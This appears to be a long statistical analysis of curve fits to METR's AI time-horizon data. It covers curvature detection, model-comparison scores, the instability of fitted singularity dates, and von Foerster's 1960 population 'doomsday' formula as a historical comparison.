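If the estimate were exactly 0.69, its 95% interval would run from −1.2 to 2.6. A value of −1.2 would mean that growth was slowing sharply, with the doubling time rising from 2.5 to 9.6 months over the two years. The hyperbola corresponding to 2.6 would have reached infinity before the last data point.

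The formula assumes many points, so it slightly overstates the standard error for 12. *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) gives an exact version for evenly spaced layers. With that version, the standard error is 0.83, which is still larger than the signal.

A scatter of 0.5 means that a typical point is off by a factor of about 1.65. That is plausible for time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* quotes an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 in log units. METR's historical margin of a factor of two in each direction corresponds to about 0.35. At 0.35, the standard error of c would be 0.68, about equal to the signal. (Errors common to all models don't bend the line, so the scatter that matters here could be smaller than these intervals suggest.)

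METR would need about 94 frontier models in two years to bring the signal up to two standard errors with σ at 0.5. Kwa and colleagues had seven for 2024 and early 2025. Even with 94 models, about half of all such data sets would give an estimate below two standard errors.

A slowdown is hard to see for the same reason. A logistic curve with r = 2.08 bends downward most sharply at its midpoint, where its curvature is −r²/4, or −1.08. Its growth rate has halved by then, but the bend is only slightly larger than one standard error.

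### What older data add, and what they mix in

If the same 12 points were spread over four years, the standard error of the curvature would be 0.24, and a curvature of 0.69 would be nearly three standard errors from zero. If models were still released at the original rate, there would be 24 points and the standard error would be 0.17. Innes points out that, at a fixed spacing, the variance of the curvature estimate falls with the fifth power of the period's length.

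The extra two years have to come from the past, though. Adding them moves the middle of the record back a year, to four years before the blow-up, where the hyperbola's curvature is only 6.2 ÷ 16, or 0.39. The signal is then 1.6 standard errors with 12 points and 2.3 with 24. That is still a clear improvement on two years of data, but the early part of a hyperbola is almost straight, so early data help less than the formula suggests.

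Old data may also come from a period when something else drove progress. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months for two years and then every four months for two years. A quadratic fitted to all four years would have a curvature of about 0.42. With 24 data points, that is 2.4 standard errors from zero, enough to pass an ordinary significance test. The hyperbola with the same growth rate and curvature would reach infinity less than two years after the last data point, even though the growth rate had changed only once.

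METR's own series has such a join. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the task results, mainly covers models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onwards. Adding the older models introduced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly. Studying curvature therefore means choosing between a short record with little statistical power and a long one that may include a change in the underlying trend.

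Researchers who study sea level have argued about the same choice for years. Haigh (2014) objects that the year when a significant acceleration first appears depends strongly on the record's start date and length. A quadratic also assumes constant curvature, so when the real curvature varies, the fit can get even the sign of the acceleration wrong. RealClimate's *Don't estimate acceleration by fitting a quadratic* (2012) constructs a sea-level curve whose rate of rise increases overall, fits a quadratic to it and gets a negative acceleration.

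### Scoring one curve against another

Analysts usually choose between curves with residual error, an information criterion or cross-validation, and each rewards something different.

Residual error is the distance between the curve and the data, usually squared and averaged. It is calculated on the same points used to fit the curve, which favours flexible curves. A quadratic includes the straight line as the special case c = 0, so its best fit can never have a larger squared error than the line's. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their squared error on the data used for fitting. Their own model had a lower error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the comparison wasn't rigorous because their model had more parameters.

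The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure errors. A 10% error counts the same for every model on a logarithmic scale, but on a scale of hours it is 72 minutes for a 12-hour horizon and six seconds for a one-minute horizon, so the score depends almost entirely on the newest models. Comparing two curves is fair only if the analyst fits and scores both on the same scale.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a charge for each parameter:

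AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood).

Here k is the number of parameters and the likelihood is the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the data. For normally distributed errors, AIC equals n times the logarithm of the average squared error, plus 2k and a constant. A lower AIC is better, and a curve that scores Δ points above the best one has relative support of e^(−Δ/2), which is 37% for a gap of 2 and under 1% for a gap of 10. For small samples, analysts use a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

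AICc scores curves on their expected accuracy on new data of the same kind, so it favours simple curves when the sample is small. Counting σ as a parameter, a quadratic fitted to 12 points must reduce the average squared error by about a third to beat a straight line, and a two-segment line must reduce it by 60%. In the two-year example, AICc would select the quadratic in only about one data set in seven, even though growth was accelerating. With so few points, a better AICc score for the exponential is weak evidence that the trend is straight.

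Cross-validation tests a curve on data left out of the fit. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one point, refits the curve to the others, scores its prediction for the missing point, and repeats this for every point. This requires no explicit penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits the noise predicts the missing points badly. In the reanalysis of METR's data, four trend shapes received nearly equal scores on this test.

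The score mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps, where the rival curves agree, because ten of any 12 held-out points have neighbours on both sides. Holding back the latest models instead would test forecasting, which is what people want the curves for, but it would also remove the points that carry most of the information about a recent bend.

### Fewer independent points than the chart shows

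In their usual form, these scores treat every data point as separate evidence, which can mislead when the points are not independent. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) compares five growth curves on 12 data points for the future number of humanoid robots. The exponential's AICc is 90 points worse than the best curve's, a gap that would normally be decisive. But the intermediate data points all follow the shape of a single Morgan Stanley scenario, and the paper warns that they are not independent observations. The gap therefore measures how much better the best curve fits that scenario than the exponential does.

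METR measured its models on a shared task suite. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 after allowing for task length and each model's horizon. The errors that matter for curvature are those shared only by models from the same period.

Such errors showed up when METR changed its task suite in January 2026. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

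Suppose the 12 models in the example came in groups of three, released close together, and errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5. They would carry about as much information as six independent models, and the standard error of c would rise from 0.97 to 1.37. Analysts don't always make this adjustment. Sea-level researchers, for example, sometimes ignore the correlation between successive readings (Bos, Williams and colleagues, 2014, *The effect of temporal correlated noise on the sea level rate*).

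Random shocks may also shift the trend itself, much as detector layers deflect a particle slightly and each deflection affects every later position. Innes's formula has a separate term for the resulting uncertainty, which shrinks as the track gets longer but not as physicists add measurements to the same length. If shocks to the pace of AI progress persist in the same way, testing more models from the same two years won't remove the uncertainty they cause.

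Keeping only record-setting models makes horizons look longer and less noisy than they are. If three models have the same true horizon of four hours and independent errors of σ = 0.5, the highest of the three estimates will typically be about 6.1 hours, because the model with the largest upward error sets the record. These records also vary less than ordinary estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.5. An analyst who estimated the noise from the records alone would therefore underestimate the standard error of c by a quarter.

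The records aren't independent either, since each has to beat the one before. An estimate that is too high by chance keeps later models off the list until one exceeds it. Because the newest horizons have the largest errors, picking the highest estimate inflates the end of the series most, which can bend a straight trend upward.

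## Published fits to the METR data and what they found

Analysts who compared curves on METR's data have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they fitted and scored the curves in different ways.

### METR's own comparison

In an appendix to the original paper, Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of the 12 frontier models from GPT-2 to o3. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (R² ≥ 0.96) in every version of the analysis. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly, but the appendix shows this only in a chart and gives no scores for them.

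An example shows why a hyperbola can fit this record so badly. Suppose a hyperbola with q = 1 passes through GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and o3's 110 minutes in April 2025. The horizon grew 3,300-fold between those dates, so the time left before the singularity must have shrunk 3,300-fold. The curve would become infinite 16 hours after o3's release. It would also give a horizon of six seconds for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with a horizon of about four minutes.

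A larger q avoids this problem, because a hyperbola approaches an exponential as q grows. The poor fit is therefore evidence against hyperbolas with a small q, but it gives little evidence about those with a large q and a distant singularity.

Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but decided against fitting them. A double exponential includes the exponential as a limiting case. When k is small, e^(kt) is close to 1 + kt, so ln h is nearly a straight line. A double exponential can therefore match any exponential fit, and with only 12 models they expected the extra parameter to fit noise. They rejected the logistic curve because its early part looks like an exponential. The data showed no sign of levelling off, so they thought it "essentially impossible to predict" when a plateau would come or how long it would last. They also noted that random-growth models that run to infinity,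 such as one Roodman applied to economic data, often have very large uncertainties.

These are good reasons to distrust a forecast from a bent curve fitted to 12 points, but they aren't evidence that the trend is straight, since they would apply equally if growth were superexponential. The paper reports that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and leaves the test for a change of slope to later work. METR still cites this comparison on its website to explain why it fits an exponential, although the comparison covers only models released up to early 2025.

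### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

In August 2025, soon after METR published GPT-5's horizon, a post on the forum LessWrong reported that hyperbolas fitted METR's horizons far better than an exponential did. The idea of fitting a hyperbola came from an analogy with physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a system approaches a critical point.

The author fixed q in advance and fitted C and t_s, so each hyperbola had two adjustable parameters, like the exponential. With q = 1, the average squared error was a third of the exponential's, and it kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40. The author still preferred values of 3 or less, partly because exponents in physics are usually around 1. Those fits put the singularity on 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

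A reader checked the code the author had shared and found that it fitted the two kinds of curve differently. It fitted the hyperbolas by minimising squared error in the horizons, measured in hours, and the exponential by minimising squared error in the logarithms of the horizons. It then scored both by squared error in hours, which favoured the hyperbolas because only they had been fitted to minimise it.

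Either way of fitting is legitimate, but a fit to logarithms can be off by many minutes on the newest models if that brings it closer to the oldest ones. Those errors count heavily when the fit is scored in hours.

When the reader refitted the exponential in hours, using the same data and formula, its total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107. This was a better fit than the hyperbola with q = 2, whose error was 0.141 in the reader's first comment and 0.209 in a fuller write-up. When the reader fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms, it did much worse than the exponential. The author agreed that the original comparison was wrong and corrected the post.

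But the corrected scores are only weak evidence for an exponential. A single extra miss of 11 minutes would account for the difference between 0.107 and 0.141, and the uncertainty in GPT-5's horizon is much larger than that. The refitted exponential also fits older models poorly. It doubles every four and a half months, and extending it back to February 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.05 seconds instead of two seconds.

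The hyperbolas fitted better as q rose to 40 and they became straighter on a logarithmic plot, which suggested that fitting the data didn't require a sharp bend. A hyperbola's growth rate is q/(t_s − t), so at the pace of these fits, q = 40 puts the singularity about two decades away. Over the years with data, such a curve is almost an exponential.

The author's three preferred dates for the singularity have all passed. The best models of November 2026 had horizons of about a working week, so those hyperbolas were wrong, but hyperbolas with later singularities remain possible. The reader also tried a double exponential, which fitted about as well as an ordinary exponential but predicted much faster growth. An S-curve with more parameters had a lower error than either and predicted much slower growth.

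### Four trends in one statistical model

A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the choice between hours and logarithms by fitting the trend directly to the models' passes and failures. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line to those estimates. The reanalysis does both at once, so uncertainty about each model's horizon is included in the uncertainty about the trend.

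It uses item-response theory, which comes from educational testing. A student's percentage of correct answers depends on which questions happened to be in the exam, so examiners estimate the student's ability and the properties of the questions together. Here the AI models take the place of students and METR's tasks take the place of questions. The chance that a model with ability θ completes a task is

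p = σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.

Each task's difficulty has two parts. One rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian later found roughly true outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes. The other is random, because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI. These differences are large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

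A model's 50% horizon is the task length whose average difficulty equals the model's ability. The horizon grows exponentially if ability rises by the same amount every year, and superexponentially if ability rises by more each year. The reanalysis fitted four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. It also allowed each model to lie above or below the trend. The data came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite and ended with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

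The four shapes had nearly equal leave-one-out scores, which sum the log probabilities of held-out results under each shape. The scores differed by at most about six points, with the power law first and the straight line last. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four.

This tie is weak evidence that the four shapes describe the trend equally well. Leave-one-out scoring of this kind usually holds out one result at a time, such as GPT-5's attempts at a particular task. GPT-5's results on the other tasks still determine its ability closely, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. If the reanalysis did this, the four shapes would have scored about the same even if one of them were clearly wrong. Holding out all of a model's results at once would test the trend more directly.

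The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. The reanalysis associates the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
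| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The dates make sense only if a month means about 730 hours, the length of a calendar month. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, so it would reach 167 hours about nine months before it reaches 730.

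Replacing the straight line with a quadratic brings the one-month date forward by 10 months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. As noted in the reanalysis, all the intervals are probably too narrow because it treats the human times as exactly known.

The reanalysis also fitted a trend with a singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior for the singularity date hardly differed from the prior, because the curve fitted the passes and failures about equally well for any date in that range.

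That result means that any singularity date the analysis produced would come from the prior. It doesn't rule out a singularity, and some dates still fit worse than others, since a singularity in 2024, for instance, would contradict all the later measurements. AI coding tools chose the priors for the whole reanalysis, and its author didn't test how much other priors would change the results. The choice of priors matters little for the doubling time, which the data determine well, but it would matter a great deal for a singularity date.

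The evidence on the direction of the bend is also mixed. In the power-law fit, the parameter that controls the bend favoured superexponential growth, and the author concluded that the data don't support growth slower than exponential. Yet the S-curve, in which ability levels off, had the second-best score of the four shapes, so the conclusion depends on which family of curves the analyst chooses.

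METR staff replied that the main analysis left out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves looked unlikely to fit those years. They guessed that the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The author then combined METR's old and new data and refitted all four shapes. The scores were even closer, within about three points of one another. The power law again came first, consistent with their guess, but the straight line again came last.

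None of the four shapes fitted the kink in the combined record well. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted a two-segment line with its break in early 2024 and concluded that the data favoured a break, but not decisively.

The reanalysis and METR also produced different estimates of the horizon at 80% success. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon of a leading model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at around 110 minutes. For a task picked at random from those of the same length, the figure was about five minutes, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. The reanalysis at first claimed that METR had ignored the differences between tasks and so overstated the 80% horizon about tenfold.

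METR staff answered that their curve already reflects those differences because they fit it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The reanalysis's author accepted that METR's method doesn't assume a task of average difficulty, but didn't accept that it captures the full spread of difficulty.

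This dispute is about the height of the trend, so it changes the forecast dates but not the shape of the curve. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a random task. That 20-month gap is larger than the gap between the straight line and the quadratic at 50% success.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

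Ge and colleagues compared their S-curve, which has its midpoint on 6 June 2025, with METR's exponential. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. They then scored both curves on the horizons, so the comparison has the same mismatch as the one in the forum post. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27 and the exponential's was 340, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch makes the comparison unfair, a caveat missing from the forum post.

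Kwa and colleagues had seen no sign of levelling off, while Ge and colleagues found a midpoint that had already passed. The horizons of 2025 show how both readings were possible. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. By tdo's figures, o3 followed with 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 with 137 minutes in August. Horizons grew by about 12 minutes a month in both intervals, so they follow a straight line on an ordinary plot, as they would in the middle of an S-curve. These large recent values almost entirely determine a fit to the horizons themselves, but on a logarithmic plot they are a few noisy points at the end of a six-year record that looks straight.

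The next record, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, broke the pattern with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a gain of over 40 minutes a month since GPT-5. METR published that estimate on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's horizons on either side of the fitted midpoint were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve's ceiling was between three and four hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was above that ceiling, although the lower end of its interval was not. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 was above it.

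Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which separates the abilities of the base model from those added by reasoning training:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Both components are S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Because the components multiply, improvements in reasoning can keep the total growing after base models level off. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

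They also tried exponentials and flexible splines for the two components, and the S-curves had by far the lowest error of the three. Yet the model with S-curve components, which has six parameters, had an average squared error of 204, against 27 for the simple three-parameter S-curve. The fitting method is probably again the reason. They fitted the six-parameter model to individual passes and failures but scored it on horizons, to which they had fitted the simple S-curve directly.

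Later data can test the two-component model's forecast, which stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours on that date. Both components had passed their midpoints by then, so each could at most double again, and the horizon could at most quadruple, to under 30 hours. The real limit would be lower, because the base component had passed its midpoint 19 months earlier and had little growth left. The working-week horizons of November 2026 exceed even 30 hours, though the human task times behind them are mostly estimates.

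Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply together. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its midpoint, then levels off. The plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of components. Growth can continue if another technique on the scale of reasoning training arrives. Ge and colleagues say that predicting whether one will arrive requires knowledge of the field.

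The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more assertive. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the question in the preprint's title with a statement. The abstract repeats the claim that the midpoint has passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Adding more S-curves makes it easier to fit the past without making the forecast more reliable. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted the sum of three S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, a count that does not measure what the systems could do. Their curve has ten parameters and an R² of 0.9996. It puts the fastest growth of the current wave around 2024 and the end of that wave between 2035 and 2040. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

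The data stop before the fitted midpoint of the current wave, so the height of its plateau is an extrapolation. A log-periodic power law, which has a built-in critical date and is known from research on financial bubbles, fit the total count almost exactly as well as the three S-curves, with an AIC of 168.88 against 168.55. That difference gives the power law 85% as much support as the S-curves, so a curve that levels off and one that heads for a critical date are effectively tied. Both were bound to have a high R², because a cumulative count never falls and each value includes all the earlier ones.

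### What the fits implied for November 2026

All the fits to METR's horizons used data that ended in 2025, so they can be tested against the November 2026 horizons of about 40 hours, or one working week. The values in the table are calculated from the published parameters and dates.

| Curve | Newest model in the fit | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 to 4 hours |
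| Exponential doubling every 207 days, continued from o3 | o3 | 13 hours |
| Exponential from the Bayesian reanalysis | GPT-5.2 | 21 hours |
| Exponential from the forum exchange, refitted in hours | GPT-5 | 24 hours |
| Two-component S-curve | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | under 30 hours |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | GPT-5 | infinite since May 2026 |

The 40-hour result is consistent with steady exponential growth, even though every finite forecast in the table was too low. The exponential forecasts of 21 and 24 hours were less than one doubling short, which is within the usual error of a single horizon. The horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to 40 hours a year later. That is three doublings, or one every four months, within the reanalysis's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for steady exponential growth. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, also describes the results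 in Kinniment and colleagues' update as continuing along an exponential.

The simple S-curve and the hyperbolas with a small q, which bend sharply near the end of their data, failed most clearly. The straight line, the quadratic and the power law, which bend gently or not at all, still cannot be told apart after a year of new data. Growth from 40 hours at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling would reach the reanalysis's one-month mark around February 2028, between the quadratic's average date of November 2027 and the straight line's of September 2028. A crossing in the summer of 2028 would fall inside the 95% intervals of all three.

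## Why fitted singularity dates are unstable

The August 2025 forum post put the singularity in November 2025, May 2026 or November 2026, depending on an exponent its author chose in advance. Such dates are less precise than they look because each comes from dividing one estimate by another, and a short data series barely constrains the divisor.

### Dividing by the curvature

A hyperbola has growth rate g = q/(t_s − t) and curvature c = q/(t_s − t)². Dividing the first by the second removes q and leaves the time to the singularity:

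T = g/c.

An analyst who measures g and c at the midpoint of the data counts T from that midpoint. In the running example of 12 models over two years, g is 2.08 and c is 0.69, so T is three years. The data end one year after the midpoint, so the fitted singularity date is two years after the end of the data.

The standard error of g is √12·σ/(L√n), or 0.25 here, which is 12% of g. The standard error of c is 0.97, which is 140% of c. Almost all the uncertainty in the date therefore comes from the curvature, c.

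Dividing by c makes this worse, because T changes very quickly when c is small. The singularity would be 15 months from the midpoint if c were one standard error higher, at 1.66, and 21 years from the midpoint if c were 0.1. If c were zero, the curve would be an exponential with no singularity. At −0.28, one standard error below the estimate, growth would be slowing down.

The table shows what would happen if the same two years were rerun many times with fresh errors. The true singularity is always three years from the midpoint, and g is held at 2.08 for simplicity.

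| Fitted singularity, counted from the midpoint | Share of data sets |
|---|---|
| Before the last data point (under 1 year) | 8% |
| 1 to 2 years | 28% |
| 2 to 5 years | 25% |
| More than 5 years | 15% |
| None, because the fitted curve bends downward | 24% |

Only a quarter of the data sets give a date between two and five years away. Another quarter would lead an analyst to conclude that growth was slowing.

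Suppose analysts published a date only when the upward bend was statistically significant. The estimate of c would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.97, or 1.90, which happens in about one data set in ten. Every published date would then be at most 2.08 ÷ 1.90 = 1.09 years from the midpoint, or about five weeks after the last data point, and nearly two years too early. In a small sample, the bend is significant only when errors exaggerate it, and exaggerating the bend makes the fitted date earlier.

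### Intervals with no upper end

The usual way to estimate the error in a ratio is to combine the percentage errors of its two parts. Here that gives T = 3.0 years with a standard error of 4.2 years, and a 95% interval from −5.3 to 11.3 years. The upper limit is an artefact of this method, so it is not evidence that a singularity will come within about a decade, even if this is the right kind of curve.

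The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out a correct interval in the 1940s, and *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains it for researchers unfamiliar with it. The method tests every possible value of T. If T is the true ratio, then g − T·c should be zero apart from random error. The interval contains every T for which the estimated difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

For a singularity half a year from the midpoint, the difference is 2.08 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 1.74, with a standard error of 0.55. That is more than three standard errors from zero, so the test rejects half a year. For ten years, the difference is −4.8 with a standard error of 9.7, so the test cannot reject ten years. For a thousand years, the difference is −688 with a standard error of 970, so the test cannot reject that or any larger value either. As the number of years T grows, the test becomes a test of whether c differs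 from zero, and c is only 0.7 standard errors from zero.

The values of T that are not ruled out are those from 0.77 years upward and those below −1.7 years. A negative T corresponds to a curve that bends downward and has no singularity ahead of it. The last model's finite horizon rules out singularity dates before the end of the data. That leaves a singularity at any date from about now onward, or no singularity at all.

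Franz distinguishes three cases. When the denominator differs significantly from zero, the interval has two ends like any other. When it does not, the set excludes either a limited range of values, as in this example, or nothing. On a plot with c on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis, T is the slope of the line from the origin to the estimated point. The error in the two estimates forms an ellipse around that point, and the limits for T are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the lines from the origin that pass through it include the vertical one, whose slope is infinite. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that this construction gives exactly Fieller's set.

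A more sophisticated method does not solve the problem of unbounded intervals. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang showing that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss the true value far more often than its stated error rate. This applies to the ordinary bootstrap, because the middle 95% of a list of resampled dates always has two ends. A method can give reliable finite limits if something other than the data keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, an analyst who assumes that growth is superexponential, with at least some minimum curvature, will get a latest possible date, but that date comes from the assumption. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data had the same problem, since its posterior range of singularity dates was almost the same as its prior range.

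Adding models would make the fitted date more precise, but slowly. With 94 frontier models in the two years, the curvature would reach two standard errors and the 95% interval for the date would have a finite upper limit, but the interval would still run from a year and a half to more than a century. Reducing the standard error of the date to six months would take about 850 frontier models.

Waiting another year helps much more. If the trend really is this hyperbola, there will then be 18 models over three years, with one year left before the singularity. The standard error of the date, calculated with the full curve rather than the approximation near the midpoint, falls from four years to about seven months, which is still more than half of the time remaining.

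### Choosing the exponent chooses the date

There is a second way to write the time left. Since g = q/(t_s − t),

T = q/g.

A series that determines the growth rate well therefore determines the ratio of T to q, but not either one separately. A curve that bends sharply toward a near date can have the same growth rate as one that bends gently toward a distant date. With a doubling time of four months, each unit of q puts the singularity another 5.8 months away, so T is 5.8 months for q = 1, 11.5 months for q = 2, and 2 years 11 months for q = 6.

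The forum post's dates follow this rule closely. Its singularity dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 were about six months apart, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little over four months. Someone who knew only the recent pace of progress could have predicted these gaps without fitting a hyperbola.

Fixing q also makes the date look well measured. If the analyst in the running example fixed q at 6.2 beforehand, they would no longer have to estimate the curvature, and the error in T would be just the 12% error in g. With the same data, the 95% interval would shrink from "now to never" to between 2.4 and 3.9 years. AI 2027 fixes q in the same way by assuming that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last.

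At the growth rate in the example, q = 1 and q = 2 put the singularity before the last data point, so the data rule out those values but, as in METR's own comparison of curves, can't rule out large values of q.

A June 2026 study fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models working without written reasoning. The exponential had an R² of 0.87 and the hyperbola 0.82. The hyperbola's singularity date shifted widely when the data were resampled, which means it depended on small changes in the data. The gap in R² is harder to interpret. With a free exponent, the hyperbola could have almost matched the exponential's R², so its lower score suggests that something in the fit kept the exponent, q, small.

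### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date of all passed three weeks ago. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. In the notation used here,

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Von Foerster's "doomsday" equation gave a date of 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The stated error was 5.5 years, so the choice of a day was a joke, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that much of von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster expected people to introduce some control on population well before that date.

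The curve was based on the idea that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and copy each other's inventions, whereas animals in a crowded space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, revisits the problem with modern statistics and credits the 1960 paper with the first observation of how well this law fits the very long run. The curve's typical error was only about 7% over two thousand years. Roodman suspects that the three researchers chose the date roughly by eye and then fitted the rest of the curve with the date held fixed.

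"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also estimates how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same formula and the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between roughly an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the predictions would have become more precise mostly because the date was closer.

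Population stayed near the curve longer than might be expected. The table compares the formula with population milestones from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and, for 2025, the UN-based estimate in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Actual population, billions | Formula, billions | Growth rate needed to stay on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5% a year |
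| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 131 | 72% |

Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987) reported that population was ahead of the formula's prediction. It was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted date in 2026, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) also dates the departure from the curve to the 1990s. By the end of 2025, the formula implied that population was doubling every six months.

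Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that the growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and was below 1% by 2020. The main cause was falling fertility. Our World in Data puts the global fertility rate at less than half its 1960s level. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by an average of 1.7% a year, while the curve required growth to rise from 1.9% to 2.5%.

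In the 1970s, population growth fell below the rate the formula required, but population itself took another twenty years to fall below the curve because it had built up a lead in the 1960s. Anyone who compared population with the formula during those two decades would have thought the forecast was doing well, although the mechanism had already stopped working. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem much sooner.

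Unlike the failure in the two-year example, this one was not mainly due to random error, since two thousand years of data leave no doubt that population growth had accelerated. The stated error of 5.5 years covered only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the possibility that families would start having fewer children.

### Dates that move away

Later fits to the same history have produced later dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) fitted world population, world output and several stock indices, and gave a common date of 2052 ± 10 years. The paper reports that a direct fit of the hyperbola to population was "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions had almost the same error.

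Their results clearly show the trade-off between the exponent and the date. The last column of the table is q/T, the growth rate that each fit implies for 1960.

| Fit to world population | Exponent q | Singularity date | Implied growth in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 0.99 | 2026 | 1.5% a year |
| Johansen and Sornette, with added oscillations | 1.4 | 2056 | 1.5% |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain hyperbola | 1.9 | 2078 | 1.6% |

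The three fits give nearly the same population growth rate for 1960, but their singularity dates differ by half a century. Similarly, *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the 1960 formula, shows that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also looks reasonable. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the record with data up to 2023 and got 2030 for the hyperbolic stretch that began around 1700. That date is close to the original one, and the exponents are close too, at exactly 1 in Yakovenko's formula and 0.99 in the original.

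Johansen and Sornette tested how much their date depended on particular data points by removing points from either end of the data and refitting the curve with oscillations. Removing recent points changed the date, while removing early points had little effect.

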